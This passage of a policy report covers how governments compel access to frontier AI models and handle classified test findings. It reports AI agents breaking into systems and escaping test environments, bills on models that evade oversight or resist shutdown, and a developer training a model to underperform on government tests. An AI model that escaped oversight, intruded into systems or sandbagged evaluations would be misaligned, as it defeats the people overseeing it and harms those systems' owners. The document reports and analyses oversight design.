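These deadlines are shorter than the 84 days that passed before OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, but they apply only to events that count as incidents. California's definition mostly covers events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, so it would probably exclude a quiet intrusion into a statistics portal. OpenAI's list, published on 2 June, covers incidents "involving deployed models". About two weeks later, the company's internal agent broke into the portal, and less than six weeks after publication, agents in one of its tests attacked Hugging Face. A law with the same wording might not cover either event.

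President Biden's 2023 executive order required some AI companies to report to the government even if nothing had gone wrong. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry in the interests of national defence. Section 705 of the act allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, companies that were developing the most powerful general-purpose models, or intended to, had to report to the Commerce Department on an ongoing basis. They had to describe their training runs, say who held the model weights and how they were protected, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers.

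Commerce began requiring these reports by late January 2024. Until then, the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of defence-related industries, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. Opponents argued that the act was about production and gave no authority to restrict anything. The institute found this argument legally weak, but agreed that permanent reporting in peacetime was unusual and raised troubling questions about executive overreach. The requirement lasted about a year, until Trump revoked the order.

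### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act makes answering questions a statutory duty, which no single official can revoke. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* sets out the steps. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a company to produce documents and any other information needed to show compliance. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 and request access through the company's interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can then order the company to correct a problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model in the EU. Companies that mislead the Commission or obstruct an evaluation risk a fine.

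The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, gives the more plausible date of 24 August for the first requests. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on the 26th. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some makers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing the models. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

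The documents were titled "Simple request for information", and the Commission can also send a stronger version. According to Euractiv, a company that does not reply can expect a second request and risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the summer's escapes and break-ins, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been and which of them had affected Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to a summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed the incident reports the act requires. Even so, the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves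 sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Fining a company cannot produce information it does not have, so the October practices on keeping logs matter more than they might appear to.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the Commission could open formal proceedings before the end of 2026, though this might slip to January. The companies have a possible defence, because the act exempts some research activities and the Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic intrusions took place during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted that it is unclear whether the act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.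 If that argument fails, the strongest legal powers any testing body holds may not apply to a model until its developer is ready to sell it.

A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information, so it has not yet used its power to evaluate these companies' models. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Commission is building its own secure test environments and is discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several research groups and two members of the European Parliament complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing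 power a company used and whether its test results are right.

### American laws that might stretch

The United States has no equivalent statute, but the suspension of Anthropic's models in June showed how broadly officials can apply an older one. The Institute for Law & AI surveyed American laws that might apply to frontier models and concluded that they could not support a full licensing system. It considered the Defense Production Act and export controls the most useful, followed by emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding, and consumer protection law.

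Most of these laws give the government leverage over a company but no information about its models. Officials can use an export control to stop a sale, but they have to learn from someone else why they should, as they learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon. Another part of the Defense Production Act could in theory let a president allocate AI chips only to companies that met certain conditions. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and the institute thought this use unlikely.

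Section 705 is the best fit because its purpose is to collect information. Presidents have delegated the power to the Commerce Department, so a revived reporting duty would not have to pass through the NSA. The duty would depend on the act being in force, however, and when the institute wrote, the act had been extended only until September 2025. Section 708 could also help, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the president has approved. Rival developers could then warn one another about dangerous capabilities without fear of being sued for colluding.

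The government is also a large customer. OpenAI suggests that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. A company could still refuse testing, but it would lose those sales. This would not require a new regulator, although it would have little effect on developers that do not sell to the government.

### The bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have made CAISI permanent, tasked it with writing voluntary standards, and required safety testing and independent audits of certain companies. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. As a single bill, it would have had to go through as many as eight House committees, so its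 authors split it into 11 bills. None had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The act would require companies that train frontier models to report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations, which a new under secretary of commerce would license. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could also suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Few other proposals mention internal use.

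Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act deals only with reporting. It was introduced on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), and would have the Commerce Department designate models by their capabilities. Developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, stolen weights, or a model's attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown. In the most serious cases, Commerce would have to inform congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to the sponsor's announcement in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. If the Medicare breach had been reportable under the bill, OpenAI's report would have been due on 19 August, a week after its security team recorded the breach and 22 days before the company told Australia.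 But the report would have gone to the US government, and Australia would have relied on officials there to pass it on.

Senators from both parties have discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test products directly and demand proof that developers take reasonable care. They have also considered requiring the government to go through the federal courts to block a model, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). OpenAI proposes making evaluation by CAISI compulsory before release, but giving CAISI no power to block a model. The developer would decide whether to release it, and would have to publish the evaluation's findings and its own response.

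In November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

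Bills that Congress does not pass before the new members take their seats in January will have to be reintroduced. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, so he may well veto new legislation. To override him, the Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. Reporting requirements have support in both parties and are probably more likely to pass than compulsory testing.

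### Deciding which models a law covers

A compulsory scheme has to say which models it applies to. Most laws so far count the arithmetic operations that a developer uses in training. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while Biden's order and California's law drew the line at 10²⁶. Engineers commonly estimate the number like this:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

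The parameters are essentially the model's weights, and the tokens are those in its training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just above the European threshold and about an eighth of the American one.

A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, so the duty can begin before the dangerous capability exists, and nobody has to test anything to know that the law applies. However, the count does not measure how dangerous a model is. Distillation can give a small model much of a larger one's ability with far fewer operations, and new post-training alone improved GLM-5.3's hacking skills. The count also doesn't reflect how long a user lets the finished model work, which made a large difference in the Lyptus tests.

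The June order and Moran's bill instead use measured capability to decide which models the government may test. This can catch a small but dangerous model, but someone has to test the model first to find out whether it qualifies. In practice, the developer runs that first test and has little reason to look hard for dangerous capabilities. The result also depends on the token limit and on which capabilities the testers check.

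The two measures work better together. A count of operations can determine which companies must report and open their models to testing, and the test results can determine what happens next. The EU does something similar, because the Commission can designate a model below its threshold if the model's capabilities justify it.

Whether a law covers a model that a company uses only internally depends on which event starts the company's duty, so neither measure settles it. If the event is a release, as in the June framework and OpenAI's compulsory evaluation, a company can use an unreleased model for a year without telling anyone. Biden's order avoided this by starting the duty with training. California's law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developers do these assessments themselves.

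Models that change after testing cause a similar problem. OpenAI proposes thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, but the developer would presumably be the first to judge whether a change had crossed one. OpenAI also proposes that outside organisations certified by CAISI periodically assess models, including internal ones. Periodic assessments deal with both problems, since an assessor who comes every three months can examine whatever the company is running that day. They could still miss a model that a company trained and misused between visits.

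### Access without a security agency in charge

None of the strongest means of access depends on an intelligence agency. The Commission, a civilian body, can demand a model, Biden's order sent sensitive reports to the Commerce Department, and the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce suspend a model's use. The American AI Security Act would put the NSA in charge, but access under that bill is strong because it is compulsory, and Congress could just as easily give a civilian agency the power to compel it.

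A statutory duty to report from the start of training, including on internal models, would probably add the most visibility. The reports should go to a civilian department that can demand the model when a report is incomplete or alarming. The NSA could receive copies and suggest tests, much as it receives voluntary incident reports under the October practices. The civilian testers would still need secure computers and staff with clearances. OpenAI suggests borrowing both from other agencies. This is cheaper than developing them in-house, but it gives the lending agency some of the influence that security control brings.

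The Federation of American Scientists is concerned that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, act as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and do not take money from AI developers. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres, and it already sponsors the ones the proposal names. The centres could catch technical mistakes, but people who distrust the NSA would have little reason to trust them more. NIST sponsors one such centre for cybersecurity, also run by MITRE, which would be a more independent choice.

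An oversight body with compulsory access also needs enough testers to use it. OpenAI's proposal would give CAISI a fixed time for each evaluation and let the company release the model without penalty if CAISI ran out of time. Companies need some protection against endless delay. OpenAI also says that Congress should build up CAISI's staff before requiring companies to submit models. If Congress imposed the requirement first, while CAISI's budget was still small, several companies could submit models in the same month and release most of them untested.

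## How classified findings are handled and disclosed

CAISI's role is to lead unclassified evaluations, but the government can make a finding secret after a tester has written it down. The general rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009 and which the White House's *Making Classification a Two-Way Street* reproduces. An official can classify information only if four conditions hold:

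- The official has "original classification authority", the power to declare something secret for the first time.
- The government owns, controls, produced or commissioned the information.
- The information belongs to one of eight categories. An AI finding would most likely fall under the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems and infrastructure, or under weapons of mass destruction.
- The official expects disclosure to damage national security and can describe the damage.

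Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure would be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

The condition about government ownership leaves a large gap for AI. If a company's engineers discover that its model can shut down a power station, officials cannot classify the discovery under the order while only the company has it. The company could publish a result that CAISI's testers would not be allowed to discuss if they had found it themselves.

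The Commerce Department's *Information Security and Classification Management* lists three department officials who can classify information: the secretary, the director for security, and the deputy under secretary of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which suspended Anthropic's models. None of them works at NIST. Under department regulations, nobody in the department can originally classify anything as Top Secret, although the president's science adviser can, according to the White House's *Original Classification Authority*.

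A CAISI tester who finds something alarming must therefore protect the finding as if it were already classified and promptly send it to an agency with an interest in the subject and the authority to classify it. That agency then has 30 days to decide whether to do so. For a finding about hacking, the agency would probably be the NSA, which could classify a civilian laboratory's result without having taken part in the test.

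The order also lets officials classify a compilation of facts that are harmless on their own. One model's score on one test may reveal little, but a table of every company's scores might show an attacker which kind of attack nobody has learned to block. Officials can classify a document even after someone has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, provided the government has not already released it and a senior official directs the review.

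Executive Order 13526 bars officials from classifying information to hide a mistake, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they are supposed to leave the information unclassified. People with authorised access can challenge a decision and appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. But the rule about doubt creates no right enforceable in court, and a company cannot use the challenge procedure if its staff have no access to the finding. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* notes that Congress was concerned enough about excessive secrecy to pass the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010.

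None of these limits applies when an agency decides not to publish. No one has said publicly that CAISI's paused reports were classified. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Khanna (2026) asked for the specific justification for the pause. He also criticised CAISI for refusing to publish its findings on how Chinese AI manipulates content.

Outsiders have had little more success obtaining the framework for reviewing models. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis in August, and sued four government offices for them on 1 September, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration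 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Information that is secret from the start

Nuclear weapons information, by contrast, is classified without any official having to decide, even if it does not belong to the government. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, or about producing the special nuclear material used in them, is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. People call such information "born secret" because even a physicist who worked out a bomb design alone at home would be creating a secret.

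The government tried to enforce this rule against a magazine in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had used interviews and public sources to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works, and *The Progressive* planned to print his article. A federal judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case about six months later, after other publications had printed similar material, so the higher courts never decided whether the rule is constitutional when applied to private citizens.

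A born-secret rule for dangerous AI capabilities, like the one for nuclear weapon design, would close the gap that lets companies publish their own findings, but it would be very hard to write. Few people need to know nuclear weapon design for their work, whereas hacking skill is mostly ordinary programming skill, and millions of people use AI models to find faults in their own software. Under such a rule, a hospital technician could produce classified information by asking a chatbot to check a server. Companies' safety researchers would also have to stop sharing findings with one another, so the government might end up knowing less about dangerous capabilities.

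The Atomic Energy Act already affects evaluations of a model's nuclear knowledge. If a model described a workable weapon design during a test, its answer could be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared. Anyone running such a test therefore needs approved computers and cleared staff before starting.

### Tiered disclosure

Nguyen and colleagues argue that an oversight body should set its disclosure rules from the first day, before it has any sensitive findings, because national security designations expand when nobody has defined them. They propose three tiers: unclassified ratings for the public, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of the capability itself.

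Under existing American law, an agency with classification authority can write a classification guide, which lists in advance what is classified and at what level. Trained staff without that authority can then apply the guide to their own reports. A guide for AI evaluations might make working attack instructions Secret and leave overall ratings unclassified. The NSA could help write it, but once it was in force, CAISI's testers could sort most findings on the day they made them.

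The Mythos tests in the spring showed how badly disclosure can go without such a rule. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the head of the NSA. An anonymous official later gave reporters a milder account, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said the model had identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. A short official rating would have informed the public better than an alarming claim followed by an anonymous correction, and would have revealed less to foreign intelligence services.

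The developer's tier also needs a firmer rule than the June order's "as appropriate". According to the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the NSA's director decides when to share an assessment with a developer. If Budd is right, a developer might not learn that its model is dangerous unless the NSA decides to tell it.

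Threat information would reach the testers through the small, cleared intelligence group that Nguyen and colleagues propose. If the group knew that foreign hackers were studying a particular make of factory equipment, it could ask the testers to cover industrial equipment with remote access, without explaining why. The testers would write the tasks, choose the scoring rule and run the test, and they could turn down the suggestion if they thought it was a waste of time.

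A very specific request would reveal what the agency knows, so the group could ask about five types of equipment when it cares about only one. The group could also influence the testers by staying silent. If its parent agency were secretly using a flaw in some equipment, the group would have a reason to steer the testers away from it. A written log of every suggestion would help a cleared reviewer notice a pattern, but it wouldn't show what the group chose not to suggest.

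### One finding, from discovery to publication

Suppose a developer gives the oversight body a new model on day 0 for a 30-day review. On day 8, the testers direct the model to attack a mock water-treatment plant, because the cleared group had asked them to include industrial equipment. The plant's pumps run on a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that thousands of real plants use. In 6 of 20 attempts, the model takes over the controller through a remote-maintenance flaw that the manufacturer does not know about.

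| Audience | What it learns | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared officials | The working attack and the instructions that produced it. A few also know which foreign hackers prompted the test. | Day 8 |
| The developer | The model can take over industrial controllers, how often it succeeds, and which safeguards failed | Day 9 |
| The controller's manufacturer and CISA | The flaw and how to reproduce it, without the model's name | Day 9 |
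| The public | A rating of "high" for hacking and a summary of what the developer changed | Day 30, with the model's release |
| The public | The flaw itself, and later most of the test report | Day 120, once plants have had time to install a fix |

The three tiers that Nguyen and colleagues propose leave out the manufacturer, even though only the manufacturer can repair the controller. The oversight body could report the flaw to the June order's clearinghouse without revealing which model found it.

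Trusted partners would need to know roughly what the developer knows. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish the criteria for choosing these partners, so that a water company, for example, could find out whether to apply.

Without a classification guide, the same finding would take much longer to process. The testers would refer it to the NSA on day 8, and the NSA would have until day 38 to decide. Until then, the testers would have to treat the finding as classified, so they could not describe it to the developer's uncleared engineers. The developer could release the model on day 30 without having heard about the controller.

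The developer's tier is also awkward because the full record of the attack is the most useful evidence for repairing a safeguard. The developer has the model and could probably reproduce the attack once it knew what to look for, so withholding the record protects little. Giving security clearances to a few engineers at each company would let the body show them everything except the intelligence about foreign hackers.

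The guide should also specify when classification ends. Under Executive Order 13526, classification lasts ten years by default if the official cannot name an earlier date or event. That is far too long for a capability that open-weight models may have within months. Since the order allows an event as the trigger, the guide could require the controller finding to be declassified when the manufacturer has distributed a fix, or when anyone can download a model that carries out the same attack. Outside researchers could then check whether the "high" rating had been justified.

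### Whether to publish the threshold

A developer also needs to know what score will get its model restricted. De Mooy proposes that the government publish its thresholds but keep its test methods secret. Under her proposal, the government would also choose from a fixed list of outcomes, give written reasons, announce restrictions promptly, and publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and how long the reviews took. Particular technical findings would be secret, but the public would know that a review took place, how long it lasted and what the result was.

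Her precedent is export control. For decades, the US government has published the thresholds above which products need an export licence, based on key length for encryption products and performance for chips. Companies can look up the thresholds, and officials do not have to reveal how they assess a product.

The usual reply is that publishing a threshold shows developers and adversaries exactly where the line is. Both precedents partly support this reply. For much of the 1990s, American companies could freely export software with 40-bit keys, so they built deliberately weak versions for foreign customers. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used other people's idle computers to find the key to a message encrypted with Netscape's export version in about eight days. In 2022, new chip rules covered processors that were both powerful and able to exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second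 or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a chip with the same computing power as its restricted A100 but a transfer speed of 400 gigabytes per second. The government rewrote the rule a year later.

The objection is weaker for models than for chips. Engineers can set a chip's transfer speed precisely, but nobody can yet set a model's hacking ability just below a limit. If a developer did train its model to be worse at hacking, and the change was hard to undo, the threshold would have achieved its purpose. If the developer only trained the model to do badly on the government's test, the government could fix this by keeping the test questions secret.

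Scale AI, which sells AI evaluation and training services, worked with CAISI to develop DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale published a description of the test and results for about 30 models, the best of which answered roughly 67 percent of the questions correctly. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the questions had to be ones no model had seen, because models learn widely distributed tests. Fenkell has a commercial interest in private tests, but the problem he describes is real.

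Outsiders may be able to infer a secret threshold from the government's decisions. If four models score 40, 52, 58 and 71 on a public hacking test, and the government allows the first two and restricts the others, anyone can guess that the threshold corresponds to a score between 52 and 58. The public test will not match the classified one perfectly, but each further decision narrows the range.

One weakness in De Mooy's comparison is that a company knows the key length of its encryption software, having chosen it, but cannot know its model's score on a secret test. A published threshold of "60 percent" would therefore be nearly useless by itself. The government would also have to describe the capability in ordinary terms, such as taking over a defended company network without human help, and name a public test that roughly indicates how a model would score on the secret one. De Mooy similarly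 suggests a public screen, based on computing power or capability, that would tell developers whether to expect a review.

Another argument for secrecy is that the framework's real use, as Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* contends, is to give the government a head start on coming capabilities, which could be valuable for both attack and defence and which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a good reason to classify test findings, but a much weaker reason to hide the general rule for deciding which models to test.

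### Deciding whether to reveal a software flaw

If a model finds a flaw in a common controller, CISA will want the manufacturer to fix it, while the NSA may want to use it to attack a foreign government. American officials have a procedure for this conflict of interest, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. It began in secret, and the White House first explained it publicly in November 2017, according to The Washington Times (2017).

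An agency that learns of a previously unknown flaw in a product submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat notifies the other agencies, and any with a stake in the flaw argue for telling the manufacturer or keeping it secret. A board of ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security, the CIA and Defense, then tries to agree. Its members consider how widely the product is used, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how valuable it is for intelligence, and how disclosure would affect companies and allies. If they cannot agree, they vote, and the losing side can appeal within the White House. The board reviews every flaw it has kept secret each year.

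*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosing a security flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. In 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws through this process, including ten it had withheld in earlier years, but did not reveal how many it kept secret.

This process gives civilian agencies more influence than the June order does. Commerce has a vote on a software flaw but no guaranteed say in the threshold for covered models. However, the process was built for a modest number of flaws. Models like Mythos Preview can find far more, and a board that meets monthly could not debate every one. It would need a default, such as telling the manufacturer within a few days unless an agency objects to that particular disclosure. The process also has an exception for flaws that agencies learn about under agreements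 with private partners. A carelessly drafted testing agreement with an AI company could fall under that exception.

The NSA's EternalBlue shows what can happen when an agency keeps a software flaw secret. The exploit used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network, and it let an attacker run programs on another computer without a password. Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA had used it for more than five years and that it had been extremely productive. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes this leak as background to the new charter.

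The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft once it knew about the theft, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. In June, NotPetya used EternalBlue and other techniques to spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, causing damage that the White House later put at about $10 billion. The American government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

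The NSA knew about the Windows flaw behind WannaCry years before the attackers did. This helped its own operations, but hospitals had only 59 days to install the fix before the attack. An oversight body could repeat this mistake if it found a flaw, classified it to protect a useful weapon, and lost control of its files. An adversary would then reveal a dangerous capability that the government already knew about.

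A warning years earlier would have given victims far more time to fix the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, and newer versions of Windows would have been sold without the flaw. It would not have prevented all the damage, since many victims had not installed a fix that had been available for two months. The defence of the NSA is that intelligence from EternalBlue may have prevented harm that outsiders cannot see. Nobody without access to the secret record can weigh that benefit against the damage.

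### The oversight body as a target for spies

An oversight body with access to every leading developer's models would hold a collection that no single company has. If spies had a 5 percent chance each year of stealing the best model from each of five developers, and the thefts were independent, their chance of stealing all five in the same year would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. If an oversight body kept copies of all five and was equally easy to rob, that chance would be 5 percent.

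Civilian agencies have had valuable collections of data stolen before. In April 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, discovered that hackers had copied its files on people who had undergone background checks for government work. The files listed relatives, foreign contacts, debts and treatment for mental illness. The theft covered 21.5 million people, and a related theft took the personnel records of 4.2 million. Because many people were in both groups, the total was about 22.1 million. The hackers also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints, which nobody can change. American officials suspected China.

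The hackers had logged in with a contractor's password, and the office did not require a second proof of identity from most users. In May 2014 it expelled one intruder but did not notice that another was already inside. The second intruder took the background files months before anyone detected the theft.

An AI oversight body can avoid the worst outcome, the theft of model weights from its systems, by never holding them. Testers can work on the developer's computers, or on sealed machines that neither side can copy from alone. This limits what a thief could steal but makes testers more dependent on the developer's cooperation. The body would still hold test questions, records of successful attacks, and comparisons between companies. It should keep each developer's results on a separate system so that one stolen password does not open all of them, and store working attacks on computers with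 no outside connection. It should also delete what it no longer needs, apply the same rules to contractors, and pay outside specialists to try to break in.

These precautions are expensive for an organisation as small as CAISI, and they are the best practical argument for giving the work to an intelligence agency. But EternalBlue leaked from the NSA, which had far better security than the personnel office. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA wanted access to every model, which would make it an even more attractive target. A civilian body could use the NSA's secure buildings and have NSA specialists inspect its defences, while its own officials decided what to test and publish.

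## Where in government the body sits

An oversight body's place in government determines who appoints its director, who can cut its budget and who can stop it from publishing. The four realistic options are an intelligence agency such as the NSA, a civilian standards agency with classified partners, a dedicated institute in a civilian ministry with ties to the security services, and an independent regulator with its own statute. The first three already do some of this work. An independent regulator for AI exists only in proposals (the EU AI Office has a regulator's powers but is a department of the Commission), but the United States has had an independent regulator for nuclear power since 1975.

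### An intelligence agency

The strongest case for putting the body in the NSA is that the agency knows what foreign hackers can already do without AI, so it can judge how much a model adds. Its staff could compare a model's attack on a mock power company with real attacks they have watched. Civilian testers get only as much of that comparison as the agency chooses to share.

The main weakness is that outsiders cannot check the NSA's findings and, after Dual_EC_DRBG, have reason to distrust them. American law adds another difficulty. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal by ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, recommends against putting an AI regulator in the Defense Department or the intelligence community because of the "US Persons rules". These rules restrict how intelligence agencies collect, keep and search information about Americans and American companies.

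The NSA can still test a model that a company volunteers. But studying how people use a model after its release requires the company's logs, which contain whatever customers typed. The company would worry about privacy if a standards agency asked for them, but its lawyers would worry about helping an intelligence agency watch Americans if the NSA asked.

### A civilian standards agency

CAISI's arrangement dates from October 2024, when a presidential memorandum made the institute a hub that could also do classified work with the security agencies, as Zelikow and colleagues describe. By May 2026, its TRAINS Taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, including the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST. The best argument for this model is that a small civilian office can consult the Energy Department on nuclear weapons, the health institutes on pathogens, and the NSA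 on hacking without belonging to any of them. An oversight body inside the NSA would have to rely on other agencies for most of its biology expertise.

The main weakness is that no statute protects CAISI. When Lutnick re-established it in 2025, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", according to the US Department of Commerce. He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The new administration had changed the centre's purpose without a vote in Congress. A year later, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo. Cairncross works in the White House and has no formal authority over NIST.

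CAISI also has two jobs that conflict. It assesses the risks of American models, but NIST expects it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. If CAISI publicly reports a serious danger in an American model, foreign regulators can use the report to argue for the rules CAISI is supposed to oppose. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same kind of conflict on a much larger scale.

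### Britain's institute

UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak relaunched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before release, and that April it agreed with its American counterpart to share access to models and test them jointly, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

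Ministers can rename, merge or close the institute because no act of Parliament created it. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposed making the institute the regulator. But Britain had no comprehensive AI law in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced new protections against AI-driven cyberattacks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the protections included no new regulatory power and placed no obligation on AI developers.

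The institute's closest tie to the intelligence services is through the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises the public and businesses. The NCSC helps the institute design its cyber tests and turns the results into advice. Adam Beaumont came from GCHQ to run the institute, but by December 2026 its chief executive was Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed the institute's name in a February 2025 speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said that its scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. He kept chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI in its remit. The main loss was the work on discrimination, because ordinary users are likely to encounter models that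 treat people unfairly and can rarely detect this by themselves.

The institute's work has stayed broader than Kyle's list. Since the speech, it has published research on whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI persuades people, whether models flatter their users, and how much AI helps with office work. It seems to have no recent work on discrimination.

### Whether security ties require silence

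Despite its closeness to GCHQ, the AI Security Institute published 18 posts from mid-June to the end of October 2026, after officials had reportedly told CAISI to pause its reports. Several were about dangerous capabilities in unreleased or newly released models, the subject an intelligence agency would have the most reason to keep secret.

The AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring show how much such a body can reveal. The institute gave the model ten attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that it later used to test Kimi K3. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos finished three times, which no earlier model had done even once. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. The institute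 warned that this failure was not reassuring, because the model got stuck on the simulation's ordinary computers rather than its industrial equipment.

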